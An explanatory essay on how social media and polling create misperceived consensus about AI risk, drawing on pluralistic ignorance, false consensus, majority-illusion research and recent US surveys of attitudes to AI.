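# How online discourse distorts perceived consensus in AI safety debates

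## How people misjudge what others think

Perceived consensus is how much agreement people think exists in a group, which may differ from the actual level. It matters in debates about AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because participants use claims about what experts or the public think as arguments. People who want governments to pause development of the most powerful systems may say that most voters agree with them, and opponents may reply that most researchers consider a catastrophe unlikely. Similar claims appear in disputes over regulation and over how much effort should go into alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Few legislators have time to work through the technical arguments, so they may rely heavily on what others seem to think.

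Much of the debate about AI safety takes place on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, TikTok, YouTube, and two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, where people write at length about the long-term risks of AI. Readers of these sites don't see a random sample of the public or of researchers. They are therefore likely to get a distorted impression of what either group thinks, but the unrepresentative sample alone doesn't prove that they do. Social psychologists had developed most of the concepts needed to test for such distortion long before people began posting about AI.

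### Beliefs about beliefs

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, such as a researcher's guess at the share of colleagues who think AI could cause human extinction. The researcher's own opinion on that question is a first-order belief. Survey researchers measure second-order beliefs with a meta-question, which asks respondents to predict how the other respondents will answer. The misperception gap is the average guess minus the measured agreement, in percentage points. If 60% of a group supports a policy and the average guess is 42%, the gap is minus 18 points. A negative gap means that people underestimate the support.

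Pluralistic ignorance is a shared error in a group's beliefs about its own opinions, so that the average guess differs from what members really think. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport, who wrote in 1924 of an "illusion of universality" in opinions and adopted the present name in a 1931 book with his student Daniel Katz. The name is a little misleading, because people in this state wrongly think they know where the group stands. Miller also insists that the term applies only to groups. One person's bad guess doesn't count, and neither do errors that cancel out, as when half the members guess too high and half too low by the same amount.

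Katz found an early case among American college students. Most white fraternity members said privately that they did not object to admitting racial minorities, yet they kept voting to exclude them because they wrongly believed that most other members objected.

### Drinking at Princeton

The classic demonstration of this is *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993), a set of four studies of undergraduates at Princeton University, where alcohol was hard to avoid. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a social life centred on eating clubs that served free drinks from Thursday to Saturday.

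Prentice and Miller first asked 132 Princeton students how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of students there, and how comfortable the average undergraduate felt. On an 11-point scale, students rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average student. If the sample resembles the student body, the mean of the students' own ratings is the average student's comfort, so their higher guesses overestimated it. The students also thought their peers were more alike than they really were, which is the illusion that Allport had described.

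The design had two weak points. The question about the average student always came second, so the order of the questions could have produced the higher rating. "The average student" is also a vague figure, to whom people might attribute almost anything. In a further survey of 242 students, Prentice and Miller therefore added a question about the respondent's friends and varied whether students rated themselves or others first. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the surveys to test AI models as stand-ins for human participants, reports that students in each survey rated themselves lower than they rated others.

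The remaining two studies examined the consequences of misjudging peers. Prentice and Miller questioned second-year students in September and again about eight weeks later, in December. The men moved their own attitudes towards the position they wrongly ascribed to the average student. The women did not, and by Wardwell's account they came to feel more alienated instead. In the last study, 94 students rated their own attitude to a new ban on beer kegs and that of the average student, then said how many signatures they would collect against the ban and how many hours they would spend planning a protest. On average, they thought other students disliked the ban more than they did themselves. Those who felt out of step in this way offered less help with the protest and expected to attend fewer reunions. Since nobody assigned students to feel out of step, the survey shows a correlation but can't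 establish its cause.

The Princeton gap was measured in comfort ratings, so it can't be converted exactly into percentage points. A 1986 study by Perkins and Berkowitz allows a more direct comparison. They showed students five statements about drinking and asked which came closest to their own view and which to the general campus attitude. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) report in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that fewer than 20% chose either of the two most permissive statements for themselves, while over 60% chose one of those two for the campus.

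All of these surveys are open to the objection that they rely on students' reports of their own opinions. A student who understates a taste for drinking on a questionnaire, but describes everyone else accurately, will look like a victim of pluralistic ignorance. Schroeder and Prentice still found some evidence that beliefs about peers matter. They randomly assigned first-year students at Princeton to one of two kinds of discussion in their first weeks, and 452 attended. Some groups heard about the misperception and talked it over, while the others discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, students from the groups that had heard about the misperception reported drinking significantly less. These are self-reports from a subsample, and there was no group without any discussion, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference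 to the kind of student who took part.

### False consensus

A quite different tendency leads people to guess that others resemble them. The false consensus effect is the tendency to guess that one's own view is more common than people who disagree guess it to be. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named it in 1977 after studying 504 Stanford undergraduates. In the largest part of the work, 320 students read one of four short stories, chose between two courses of action and estimated what percentage of their peers would choose the same way. Students who had picked an option gave higher estimates for it than students who had rejected it. Liu and colleagues calculate that the data are around a hundred million times more likely if the effect exists than if it doesn't. (That is a statement about certainty. It says little about how large the effect was.)

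This result is compatible with the Princeton one, even though Princeton students thought their peers were different from themselves and Stanford students thought theirs were similar, because the two studies involve different errors. Researchers measure pluralistic ignorance by comparing the whole group's average guess with what the group actually thinks, whereas false consensus is the difference between the guesses of people who hold a view and the guesses of people who don't, regardless of which guesses are accurate.

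A group can show pluralistic ignorance and a false consensus effect at the same time. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers hold some view about AI. Those 60 guess, on average, that 50% of the group holds it, and the other 40 guess 30%. The average guess across all 100 is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42%, so the misperception gap is minus 18 points and the group shows pluralistic ignorance. The holders' guess is also 20 points above the non-holders' guess, which is a false consensus effect. With different guesses, either error can occur alone.

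| Invented guesses (true share: 60%) | Holders guess | Others guess | Average guess | Misperception gap | Holders minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 50% | 30% | 42% | −18 points | +20 points |
| False consensus only | 72% | 42% | 60% | 0 | +30 points |
| Pluralistic ignorance only | 42% | 42% | 42% | −18 points | 0 |

In the row with both errors, even people who hold the view underestimate how many others share it. They still show a "false consensus" effect because their guesses are higher than those of people who don't hold the view. Evidence that people on each side of a dispute overrate their own support therefore doesn't show that the average guess is too high. In the row with false consensus alone, the errors cancel across the group, which is why, according to Miller, projecting one's own view onto others does not by itself produce a collective error.

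### When online discourse is to blame

There are good reasons to suspect that online discussion creates misperception gaps. People in a large group cannot observe everyone, so they infer the group's opinion from the members who speak up, who tend to be unrepresentative. Miller cites a 1972 study at Vassar, then known as a liberal college, where students thought their peers were more liberal than they actually were. The researcher, Korte, attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff. Online, a few prolific accounts can have the same effect. They can also produce a majority illusion, in which a minority view looks like the majority view to most people because its holders have many followers. The error can grow when people who disagree with the visible minority stay silent. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karle and Gelfand, 2026)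 mentions Republican supporters of childhood vaccines, a majority within their party, who expect conflict in online spaces dominated by opponents of vaccination and so take less part in the discussion, which makes them even less visible to anyone who judges the party by its posts.

A plausible mechanism is still only a suspect. To show that online discourse distorts perceived consensus, a researcher needs three measurements:

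- **Real opinion:** what members of the group think, ideally from a probability sample, which is a sample drawn at random from a known population so that its results can be generalised to that population.
- **Perceived opinion:** what people guess the group thinks, in answer to the same question with the same wording.
- **Exposure to the discourse:** how much of the online discussion each person sees, and preferably which opinions appear in it.

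Many studies measure only what people think and what they believe others think. Comparing the two can show that a gap exists and how large it is, but not what causes it. Prentice and Miller found pluralistic ignorance at Princeton in 1993, before any of today's social media platforms existed, so such a gap can arise without them.

Comparing the imaginary researchers by how much they read AI forums can help show whether exposure affects their guesses. Half of them read the forums every day and half never do, and the average guess is still 42% against a true 60%. If the daily readers guess 41% and the others 43%, the forums can hardly have produced the 18-point gap. If the daily readers guess 27% and the others 57%, the forums become a plausible cause, but people who already feel outnumbered may be the ones who seek them out. Randomly assigning people to read more or less of the discussion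 would settle the question, but it is expensive and seldom practical over the months or years in which such impressions form.

Several causes can open a gap with no help from the internet, and Gavrilets and colleagues have modelled one of them: beliefs about a group can simply lag behind the group. In their model each person has an attitude *y* towards a new norm and a belief *ỹ* about the average attitude of everyone else. At each step the belief changes as follows:

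*new ỹ = ỹ + α(y − ỹ) + β(x̄ − ỹ) + γb*

The α term pulls the belief towards the person's own attitude, which is projection. The β term pulls it towards *x̄*, the average behaviour that people display in public, and the last term is the effect of *b*, the practical benefit of the new norm. Attitudes follow a similar rule. In societies that tolerate departures from convention, Gavrilets and colleagues assume that attitudes respond more strongly to the benefit than beliefs about others do, so people change their minds faster than they notice others doing the same. This produces a sharp but temporary peak of pluralistic ignorance, even though they deliberately left unrepresentative samples and distorting algorithms out of the model. Opinion about a technology that changes every few months seems likely to show this kind of lag.

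Cautious guessing is another possible cause. Someone with no idea of the answer may guess near 50%, which understates large majorities and overstates small minorities. Gavrilets and colleagues cite international findings on affirmative action that fit this pattern: people underestimated approval in countries where most approved and overestimated it where few did. The same tendency could contribute to the widely reported underestimates of support for climate action. Before attributing an underestimate to a platform, it therefore helps to check whether people who never use the platform make it too.

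A misperception gap also has no bearing on whether the misjudged view is correct. Discovering that 60% of researchers hold an opinion, when everyone had supposed 42% did, corrects a belief about researchers, but the opinion itself may still be true or false. Agreement among experts is evidence when they have examined a question separately and reached the same answer. It counts for less when some of them adopted the view because they thought their colleagues held it, as the Princeton men drifted towards what they wrongly believed the average student thought. A survey can then accurately measure a real majority even though much of the agreement comes from people copying what they took to be the prevailing view.

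## Who posts about AI on X and whose posts get seen

Much of the argument about AI among companies, researchers, reporters and policy staff takes place on X, and many of them probably get their sense of what others believe there. A reader of X hears only from people who joined the site, chose to post and wrote something that reached that reader's feed. Each step can change the mix of opinions the reader sees.

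### Who uses X

Pollsters disagree about how many Americans use X. In the polling company Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), run in early September despite its title, 38% of 1,519 US adults reported ever using the site. Pew Research Center got 18% from 5,511 adults surveyed between January and June 2026, down from 21% in 2025.

Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, and Verasight had also found 38% a few weeks earlier. Differences in recruitment are the more likely cause. Pew draws home addresses at random and lets people answer online, by post or by phone. According to Verasight's *Fewer than four in ten Americans use X*, the company builds its panel partly from random addresses and text messages and partly by targeting people online, which probably brings in more heavy internet users. Its figure for Reddit was also far above Pew's (46% against 26% in 2025), although its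 figure for TikTok was slightly lower. Pew's number is the safer estimate for the country as a whole, but it includes occasional visitors. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), only 10% of adults reported using X every day.

Pew's 2026 survey also shows which Americans are more likely to use it.

| US adults | Share who use X |
|---|---|
| All | 18% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% |
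| Aged 65 and over | 7% |
| Men | 23% |
| Women | 14% |
| College graduates | 22% |
| High school or less | 14% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 24% |
| Income below $30,000 | 14% |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 20% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 19% |

Since men and women are about equally numerous, roughly six in ten American users of X are men. The party balance has moved around. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use the site in 2023, by 26% to 20%. Republicans led by 24% to 19% in 2025, and a year later the two were almost level. (Verasight's party figures for X are identical to its education figures, digit for digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

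None of this shows that X users think differently about AI. No pollster appears to have published separate results on attitudes to AI for people who use X and people who don't. Verasight asked the same respondents which sites they used and how they felt about AI, and half agreed that AI's rise made them anxious. But Verasight broke the answers down by age, income, sex, education, party and race, not by platform.

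A rough calculation suggests that the age mix of X's users has little effect on how many of them are anxious about AI. In Verasight's survey, 53% of adults under 30 felt anxious about AI, as did 56% of those over 64 and about 45% of those in between. Weighting these groups by Pew's figures for how often each uses X changes the overall share by less than one percentage point. X users could still differ from other people of the same age. Gallup found that they believed more strongly than users of other platforms that citizens can influence the country, but whether they also differ on AI is unknown.

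### A few accounts write most of the posts

In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* (June 2024), 65% of X users said they did not post at all. Only 14% said at least some of their posts were about politics, while 74% saw at least some political posts there.

The best counts of actual posts are older. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* asked survey respondents for their account names and examined 917 public accounts between June and September 2021. The most active quarter of users produced 97% of all tweets, including replies and retweets. The median user in that quarter tweeted 65 times a month, and the median for everyone else was zero. Only 14% of the active group's posts were original tweets, and about half were retweets. A 2019 Pew study attributed 80% of tweets to the most active 10% of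 users.

Suppose that 20 of 100 users hold some view about AI and post five times as often as the other 80. For every 80 posts from the majority, the minority writes 20 × 5 = 100, which is 100 of 180 posts, or 56%. In general, if a share *p* of users hold a view and post *r* times as often as the rest, their share of posts is

*share of posts = pr / (pr + 1 − p)*

A view held by a share *p* of users fills more than half the posts once its holders post more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as other users. That threshold is 4 times for a view held by 20% of users, 9 times for 10% and 19 times for 5%. Differences of this size between individual people are common. By Pew's 2021 count, the average user in the most active quarter wrote about 97 times as much as the average user in the other three quarters.

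But unequal posting rates distort the picture only if they correlate with opinions. Under Pew's split, 25 of the same 100 users write 97% of the posts. If the 20 people who hold the view are as common among the heavy posters as among everyone else, five of the 25 hold it, and together the 20 write 20% of the posts. They write just over half the posts only if 13 of the 25 heavy posters hold the view.

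The evidence on whether heavy posters think differently is mixed. Pew found in 2021 that people who tweeted a lot were fairly similar to other users in their basic characteristics and attitudes, apart from being younger. But Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found that people who said they posted most often about politics also had the largest gap between their warmth towards one party and towards the other. The data came from the American National Election Studies, large surveys built on random samples of addresses. Posting about AI regulation seems closer to posting about politics than to tweeting in general, though neither Pew nor Törnberg looked at it separately.

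Törnberg's results also show how much the politics of a site's posts can differ from the politics of its users. When Törnberg weighted respondents by how often they posted, Democratic voters led on Twitter by about 56 percentage points in 2020. By 2024 Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of about 73 points, although the site's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. The national popular vote moved by about six points between those two elections. Much of the swing on Twitter came from Democrats who still visited but had stopped posting, so anyone who judged opinion by the posts would have mistaken their silence for a change of opinion.

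Some people also hold back for fear of the response. In Pew's 2024 survey, 11% of X users posted but never about politics. Of these, 42% said they avoided the subject partly to escape criticism or harassment, while 51% thought that posting about it wouldn't make a difference.

Counting posts about AI therefore doesn't show how many people wrote them, since a hundred unfavourable tweets might come from a hundred people or from five. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, used a classifier to label tweets about ChatGPT favourable, neutral or unfavourable. The unfavourable label also covers both dislike of ChatGPT and concern about its impact, so a tweet from an enthusiast who worries about job losses could get the same label as one from someone who thinks the product is useless.

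Readers also may not form their impressions by counting posts. When Pew asked X users in 2024 which way the political content they saw leaned, 19% answered mostly liberal and 18% mostly conservative, while 31% said neither. These answers may all be accurate, because each user sees a different selection of posts.

### What ranking and readers add

X's main feed uses software to predict which posts each reader will like, reply to or repost, and places those higher instead of simply listing posts in chronological order. Posts that provoke reactions therefore reach more people, and some of those people also react, which raises the predicted chance that the next reader will react.

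In the example above, the minority wrote 100 of 180 posts. If the ranking shows each of those posts to twice as many readers as a post from the majority, the minority's posts get 200 of every 280 views, or 71%, even though only one user in five holds that view. The factor of two is invented. The real one depends on which posts about AI get the most reactions, and it could be smaller or could favour the majority.

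*Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, a review by Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), argues that the norms people encounter on social media tend to be more extreme than those offline, and that this produces pluralistic ignorance. The review draws on existing research in political science, psychology and cognitive science, and it covers social norms in general rather than AI debates.

Readers can also misjudge the posts they see. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in five studies of Twitter in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*. Dolan (2023), in *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*, reports that Brady's team suspected that platform design helps cause the error.

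In the first three studies, researchers messaged people who had just tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt while writing. Other participants then read the tweets and estimated the writers' outrage. Nordot, a news site that republished Dolan's report, gives the samples as 333 writers and 650 readers. The readers overestimated outrage but not happiness, which suggests that they do not exaggerate every emotion. The error was larger among people who spent more time on social media learning about politics. Exposure is rarely measured, but this finding is only a correlation.

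Like the Princeton drinking surveys, this comparison relies on self-reports. Writers who have calmed down or are embarrassed may report less anger than their tweets expressed, in which case readers judged the anger more accurately than it appears.

The other two studies were experiments. The researchers sorted tweets by how much earlier readers had overestimated their outrage, then built one feed from the tweets with large overestimates and another from those with small ones. People who saw the first feed judged the whole network to be angrier, more extreme and more hostile to the other side, and rated expressions of outrage as more acceptable. They still considered outraged tweets less appropriate than neutral ones, as Silver (2023) points out in slides on the paper for a student journal club, though the difference was smaller than among people who saw the second feed.

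Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies, but still reproduced every reported effect after correcting it. The effect on social appropriateness was 0.67. Carriere also drew 2,000 repeated samples from the data and got a 95% confidence interval of 2.09 to 2.51, apparently for the difference between the two feeds in how angry people thought the network was. The narrow interval means the experiment measured the difference precisely, but it doesn't show that everyday feeds produce a difference of that size.

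In their commentary *Amplification of emotion on social media*, Goldenberg and Willer (2023) emphasise that the work adds readers' biases to the known effects of people who write and share emotional posts. The role of ranking is less certain because researchers chose the tweets in each feed. The results show how an angry-looking selection affects readers, but not that X's software makes such a selection. The tweets were about politics in general, and none of the five studies tested opinions about AI. If the result carries over, someone who reads many posts about AI risk could overestimate how far apart the members of the two camps are, even while judging the size of each camp about right.

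### The majority illusion

A minority can look like a majority even when everyone posts equally often and no algorithm ranks the posts. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* and traced it to the friendship paradox, which is that most people have fewer friends than their friends do. Popular people appear in many friend lists, so a trait they share appears in many lists too.

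Lerman and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 14 people, three of whom have some trait. When the three occupy certain positions in the network, each of the other 11 finds the trait in at least half of their contacts. When three people in different positions have it, none of the other 11 finds it in at least half of their contacts.

A slightly larger invented network has 15 people, three of whom are hubs. Each of the 12 ordinary members is in contact with two hubs and one other ordinary member. Each hub is in contact with eight ordinary members and no other hubs. Three of the 15 people, or 20%, think governments should pause AI development. The table compares what people see when those three are the hubs with what they see when those three are ordinary members.

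| | The three hubs hold the view | Three ordinary members hold it |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% |
| People who see the view in most of their contacts | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average share seen among contacts | 53% | 12% |
| Misperception gap, if people guess what they see | +33 points | −8 points |
| Correlation between number of contacts and holding the view | 1 | −0.25 |

In the first arrangement, every ordinary member sees two supporters among three contacts and concludes that most people favour a pause. The hubs are the three best-known supporters, but all eight of each hub's contacts disagree with them, so each hub would feel completely alone.

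Lerman and colleagues express the advantage of the hubs in a formula. If *p(k)* is the share of people who have *k* contacts and *⟨k⟩* is the average number of contacts, then the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to a person with *k* contacts is

*q(k) = k × p(k) / ⟨k⟩*

Members of the invented network have four contacts on average, so the chance that a link leads to a hub is 8 × 0.2 / 4 = 40%, twice the hubs' share of the population. Hubs make up even more of an ordinary member's contacts, two in three, because they connect only to ordinary members. Lerman and colleagues call such a network disassortative, meaning that well-connected people tend to link to poorly connected ones. The illusion is strongest in such networks, and it grows as the trait becomes more concentrated among the well connected.

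They simulated networks of 10,000 people in which a few had very many contacts and most had few, and gave a trait to 5% of the people. In the most unequal networks, 60% to 80% of people could see the trait in a majority of their contacts. The effect was much smaller in networks where people had more similar numbers of contacts.

In a real network of political blogs that linked to one another, as many as 60% to 70% could see a majority with the trait when only 20% of all the blogs had it. The effect was weaker among physicists who had written papers together and among users of the news site Digg who followed each other.

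A smaller example is the friendship network of a 34-member karate club, which researchers often use for illustration. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) describes a case in which eight members hold an unpopular belief and 24 of the other 26 find it in at least half of their friends.

All these cases combined real links with artificial opinions. Lerman and colleagues assigned the trait themselves, then moved it towards better-connected people to see how strong the illusion could become. Their results show what can happen in a network, but give little evidence of how often it does. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) adds that in some networks no arrangement of opinions can put most members under the illusion, while in others every member can be under it at once.

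Applying the result to X also takes some care, because Lerman and colleagues studied only two-way links and discarded every case on Digg where just one person followed the other. On X, people don't have to follow each other back, so a few accounts can gather enormous audiences who never appear in their own feeds. That seems likely to strengthen the illusion. Finding out whether it exists for AI would require knowing who follows whom and what all of these people think, including those who never post.

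The illusion can also become real if people adopt a view once at least half of their contacts hold it. Under that rule, all 12 ordinary members in the first arrangement of the invented network adopt the view at the next step, raising support from 20% to 100%, while nobody changes in the second arrangement. Lerman and colleagues use a similar rule to explain how a few early adopters can set off a large shift. They also suggest that the friendship paradox may help explain why adolescents overestimate how much their friends drink.

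### Paid and automated posts

A sponsor who wants a policy on AI to look popular can use the same mechanisms. If 100 users post once each and 20 of them favour the policy, adding 61 favourable posts, from paid writers or software, would bring support to 81 of 161 posts, a bare majority. The median active user in Pew's 2021 data tweeted 65 times a month, so one account posting at that rate could add all 61 within a month.

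Those posts would still need readers, and a new account has few followers. A sponsor can instead pay people who already have large audiences. In the 15-person network, endorsements from the three hubs give 12 people the impression that a majority supports the policy, while endorsements from three ordinary members give nobody that impression. A campaign's cost and number of posts are therefore poor guides to its effect.

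None of the studies of X above measured what readers of the posts thought other people believed about AI, so they can't show whether a campaign changed those estimates. Their evidence explains how paid posting could widen a gap between perceived and actual opinion about AI, but it can't show whether such a gap exists or how large it is.

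## Short videos and opinion polls on the public's view of AI

Someone who followed AI on TikTok and YouTube instead of X would probably see far more videos of people enjoying it than attacking it, but pollsters usually find that more Americans are worried about AI than pleased with it. Both can be true because people can use something often and still think it is bad for the country.

### What 25,000 videos contained

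The best evidence on the videos is *Memes > Doom*, which the newsletter Free Systems published in June 2026. Its team searched TikTok and YouTube for keywords that suggested positive or negative feelings about AI and collected roughly 25,000 videos posted that year, with more than two billion views in total. The team transcribed them with Whisper, a speech-recognition program, and used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, to sort them in several passes. The models labeled each video's relevance and stance, rechecked those labels more strictly, and assigned the video to a topic from a fixed list. The team set the thresholds for these steps by auditing samples by hand, and weighted each topic by views.

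Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos that opposed it by about 3 to 1. After watching many of them, the team found the labels "positive" and "negative" crude and called the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" instead.

Memes and visual effects made with AI, such as dancing pandas, made up 43% of the adopting content. Advice on work, job hunting and money came to 25%, creative tools to 15%, learning to 8% and AI companions to 4%. Scientific breakthroughs, which AI companies often present as the technology's main benefit, made up 1%.

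Among resisters, the largest topic was the complaint that AI steals from artists and ruins creative work (22%), followed by deepfakes and misinformation (19%), job loss (13%), general hatred of AI (13%), existential risk (8%), and energy use and data centres (6%). If the resisting side received a quarter of all views, existential risk accounted for 8% of that quarter, or 2% of all views.

Free Systems concludes that the popular conversation about AI has little in common with the one among politicians, AI companies and safety advocates. Even the videos on existential risk often came from that smaller circle, since many of the most popular ones showed well-known figures such as AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving their opinions. Videos about jobs were more personal, and many described how a particular person had lost work. On TikTok they often dealt with manual and service jobs, while AI companies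 mostly warn about office jobs.

### Why views don't measure approval

People can make or watch AI videos without approving of AI. One commenter on the study pointed out that a video with two million views and many complaints about "AI slop" would get the same label as one that people loved. Another doubted that AI-made memes should count as positive, because using AI in a video doesn't show what someone thinks of it.

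If the 3-to-1 ratio also holds for views, 75 of every 100 views go to adopting videos and 25 to resisting ones. Excluding memes and effects reduces the 75 to 43 and the ratio to about 1.7 to 1. Excluding creative tools as well leaves 32 to 25, or less than 1.3 to 1. Most of the adopters' lead therefore comes from people who may have no opinion about AI beyond finding it useful for making videos.

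Creators may also post for reasons unrelated to their views. AI makes clips cheap to produce, and platforms reward watch time, so someone seeking an audience can post many AI clips, while someone who dislikes AI may not mention it. Ranking systems like X's can then help the clips collect views from people who scroll past or watch in irritation.

The search may also have skewed the ratio. Free Systems could only find videos that matched its keywords, so a list with more enthusiastic words than hostile ones would favour adopters before any model classified the videos. People who make AI clips have good reason to put "AI" in the title because it attracts viewers, while a warehouse worker complaining about new scheduling software might never use the term. The method Free Systems describes also does not limit the videos to American creators or viewers, although the conclusions are about Americans.

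### What random samples of Americans think

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. When Pew first asked in 2021, with slightly different wording, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. The share who are more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023.

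Other polls with probability samples also leaned negative. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive one, and 35% thought the two would balance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared these results with random-sample polls by Gallup and Ipsos, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

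People can use AI and still dislike it. According to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), about half of adults use chatbots. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI, but they are also more likely than older people to expect it to harm them and society. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans in Quinnipiac polls who said they had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%.

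People who use AI heavily like it more than people who don't. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. But even the heavy users were evenly split, which is far from the 3-to-1 ratio in the videos. The videos could accurately show how people use AI and still be a poor guide to what they think of it.

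Free Systems accepts that social media over-represents the "chronically online" and that its ratio doesn't prove that public sentiment is positive, but it still treats the videos as an early sign of where opinion is heading. It argues that opinion on AI is still forming, and that people come across the technology in their feeds before their views show up in polls. This argument is most persuasive for subjects that pollsters haven't thought to ask about, such as the organised campaigns against AI art. But a single count of videos can't show whether polls will follow them. When Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question in September, 53% still expected more harm than good and 34% the reverse. Three months is a short test, and a better one would repeat the video count several times and compare it with later polls.

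### Why the polls disagree

Some polls show much more favourable views of AI. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026), a New York Post article, reports that 56% of registered voters in a July poll by the research company HarrisX viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. In March, NBC News (2026) found that only 26% of registered voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Fox News found 43% of voters favourable and 54% unfavourable in the spring. In a Napolitan News Service (2026) poll, 39% of voters said programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 39% said they were bad.

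In the table, the last column leaves out everyone who chose a middle option or gave no opinion.

| Poll (2026) | Sponsor | Sample | Positive | Negative | Positive share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Mainly the Pew Charitable Trusts | Adults, random panel | 9% | 52% | 15% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | The centre itself | Adults, random panel | 18% | 39% | 32% |
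| NBC News, March | NBC News | Registered voters, phone and text | 26% | 46% | 36% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Quinnipiac University | Adults, random phone calls | 34% | 55% | 38% |
| Fox News, spring | Fox News | Voters, from voter files | 43% | 54% | 44% |
| Napolitan News Service, March | Napolitan News Service | Registered voters, online | 39% | 39% | 50% |
| HarrisX, from Barrab, July | Not stated | Registered voters, method not stated | 56% | 36% | 61% |

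Anyone who treated the videos as a measure of opinion would put the last column at about 75%. That guess would be 60 points too high by Pew's measure, 37 by Quinnipiac's and only 14 by HarrisX's. So even the size of the error depends on the yardstick. (Free Systems didn't ask viewers what they thought the public believed, so nobody knows how many would guess this way.)

Neither the answer options nor the timing explains much of the gap between NBC and HarrisX. NBC let people choose "neutral", and 27% did, but counting all of them as favourable would raise NBC's total only to 53%. NBC also asked voters whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and 34% said they did while 57% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). Among those who took a side, 37% were positive, close to the 36% in the table. As for timing, Quinnipiac's results hardly changed between March and September.

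The samples are a more likely cause. HarrisX's website gives neither the wording of its question nor its sampling method. But in the same month HarrisX helped run the July Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026), a regular survey of registered voters that, according to its notes on method, recruits people through opt-in web panels, which anyone can join. Like Verasight's panel, these probably contain too many heavy internet users, and the Harris pollsters' adjustment for how likely people are to be online may not fully correct for that. In *Views of AI and data centers*, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also uses an online panel, put favourable views at 49% overall and 63% among men under 55.

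Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison because one had found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and got 3%.

Still, opt-in panels don't always produce positive answers about AI. In the July Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, 60% called AI a huge advancement, but 57% thought it more likely to degrade society and cause mass unemployment than to add value, and 67% wanted to slow the rush. A newspaper could have run a positive or a negative headline based on the same poll.

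The easiest way for a sponsor to influence what people hear about a poll is to choose the questions and publicise the most convenient answers. These polls don't prove that any sponsor did so. Showing it would require different sponsors to put the same question to similar samples. NBC and Fox News, whose audiences have very different politics, both found more voters against AI than for it. The HarrisX figure deserves the most caution because its sponsor and question are unknown.

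### What people mean by "AI"

Even two polls with good samples can measure different things, because respondents differ in what they take "AI" to mean. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

In 2025, Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and they split 42% to 41%. Pew found five times as many people concerned about AI as excited about it that year. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* investigated the difference by asking 500 US adults the Ipsos question in October 2025. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered.

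Half agreed that the benefits were greater and 20% disagreed. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had also considered effects on society, including jobs, privacy and who would profit, of whom 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

These figures make it possible to work out how much the difference in focus can explain. If a share *s* of respondents considers society, then

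*agree = 62 − 31s* and *disagree = 10 + 29s*

If 36% of people considered society (*s* = 0.36), the formulas give 51% and 20%, close to the actual result. The two sides would tie only if 87% of people considered society. Even if everyone did, the split would be 31% to 39%, a much smaller gap than Pew's. Asking about excitement and concern must therefore account for some of Pew's gap, and differences between the samples may also contribute.

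People can be both concerned and excited about AI. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately in March and found 80% of adults at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both. Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, which can reduce the "excited" share to 9%.

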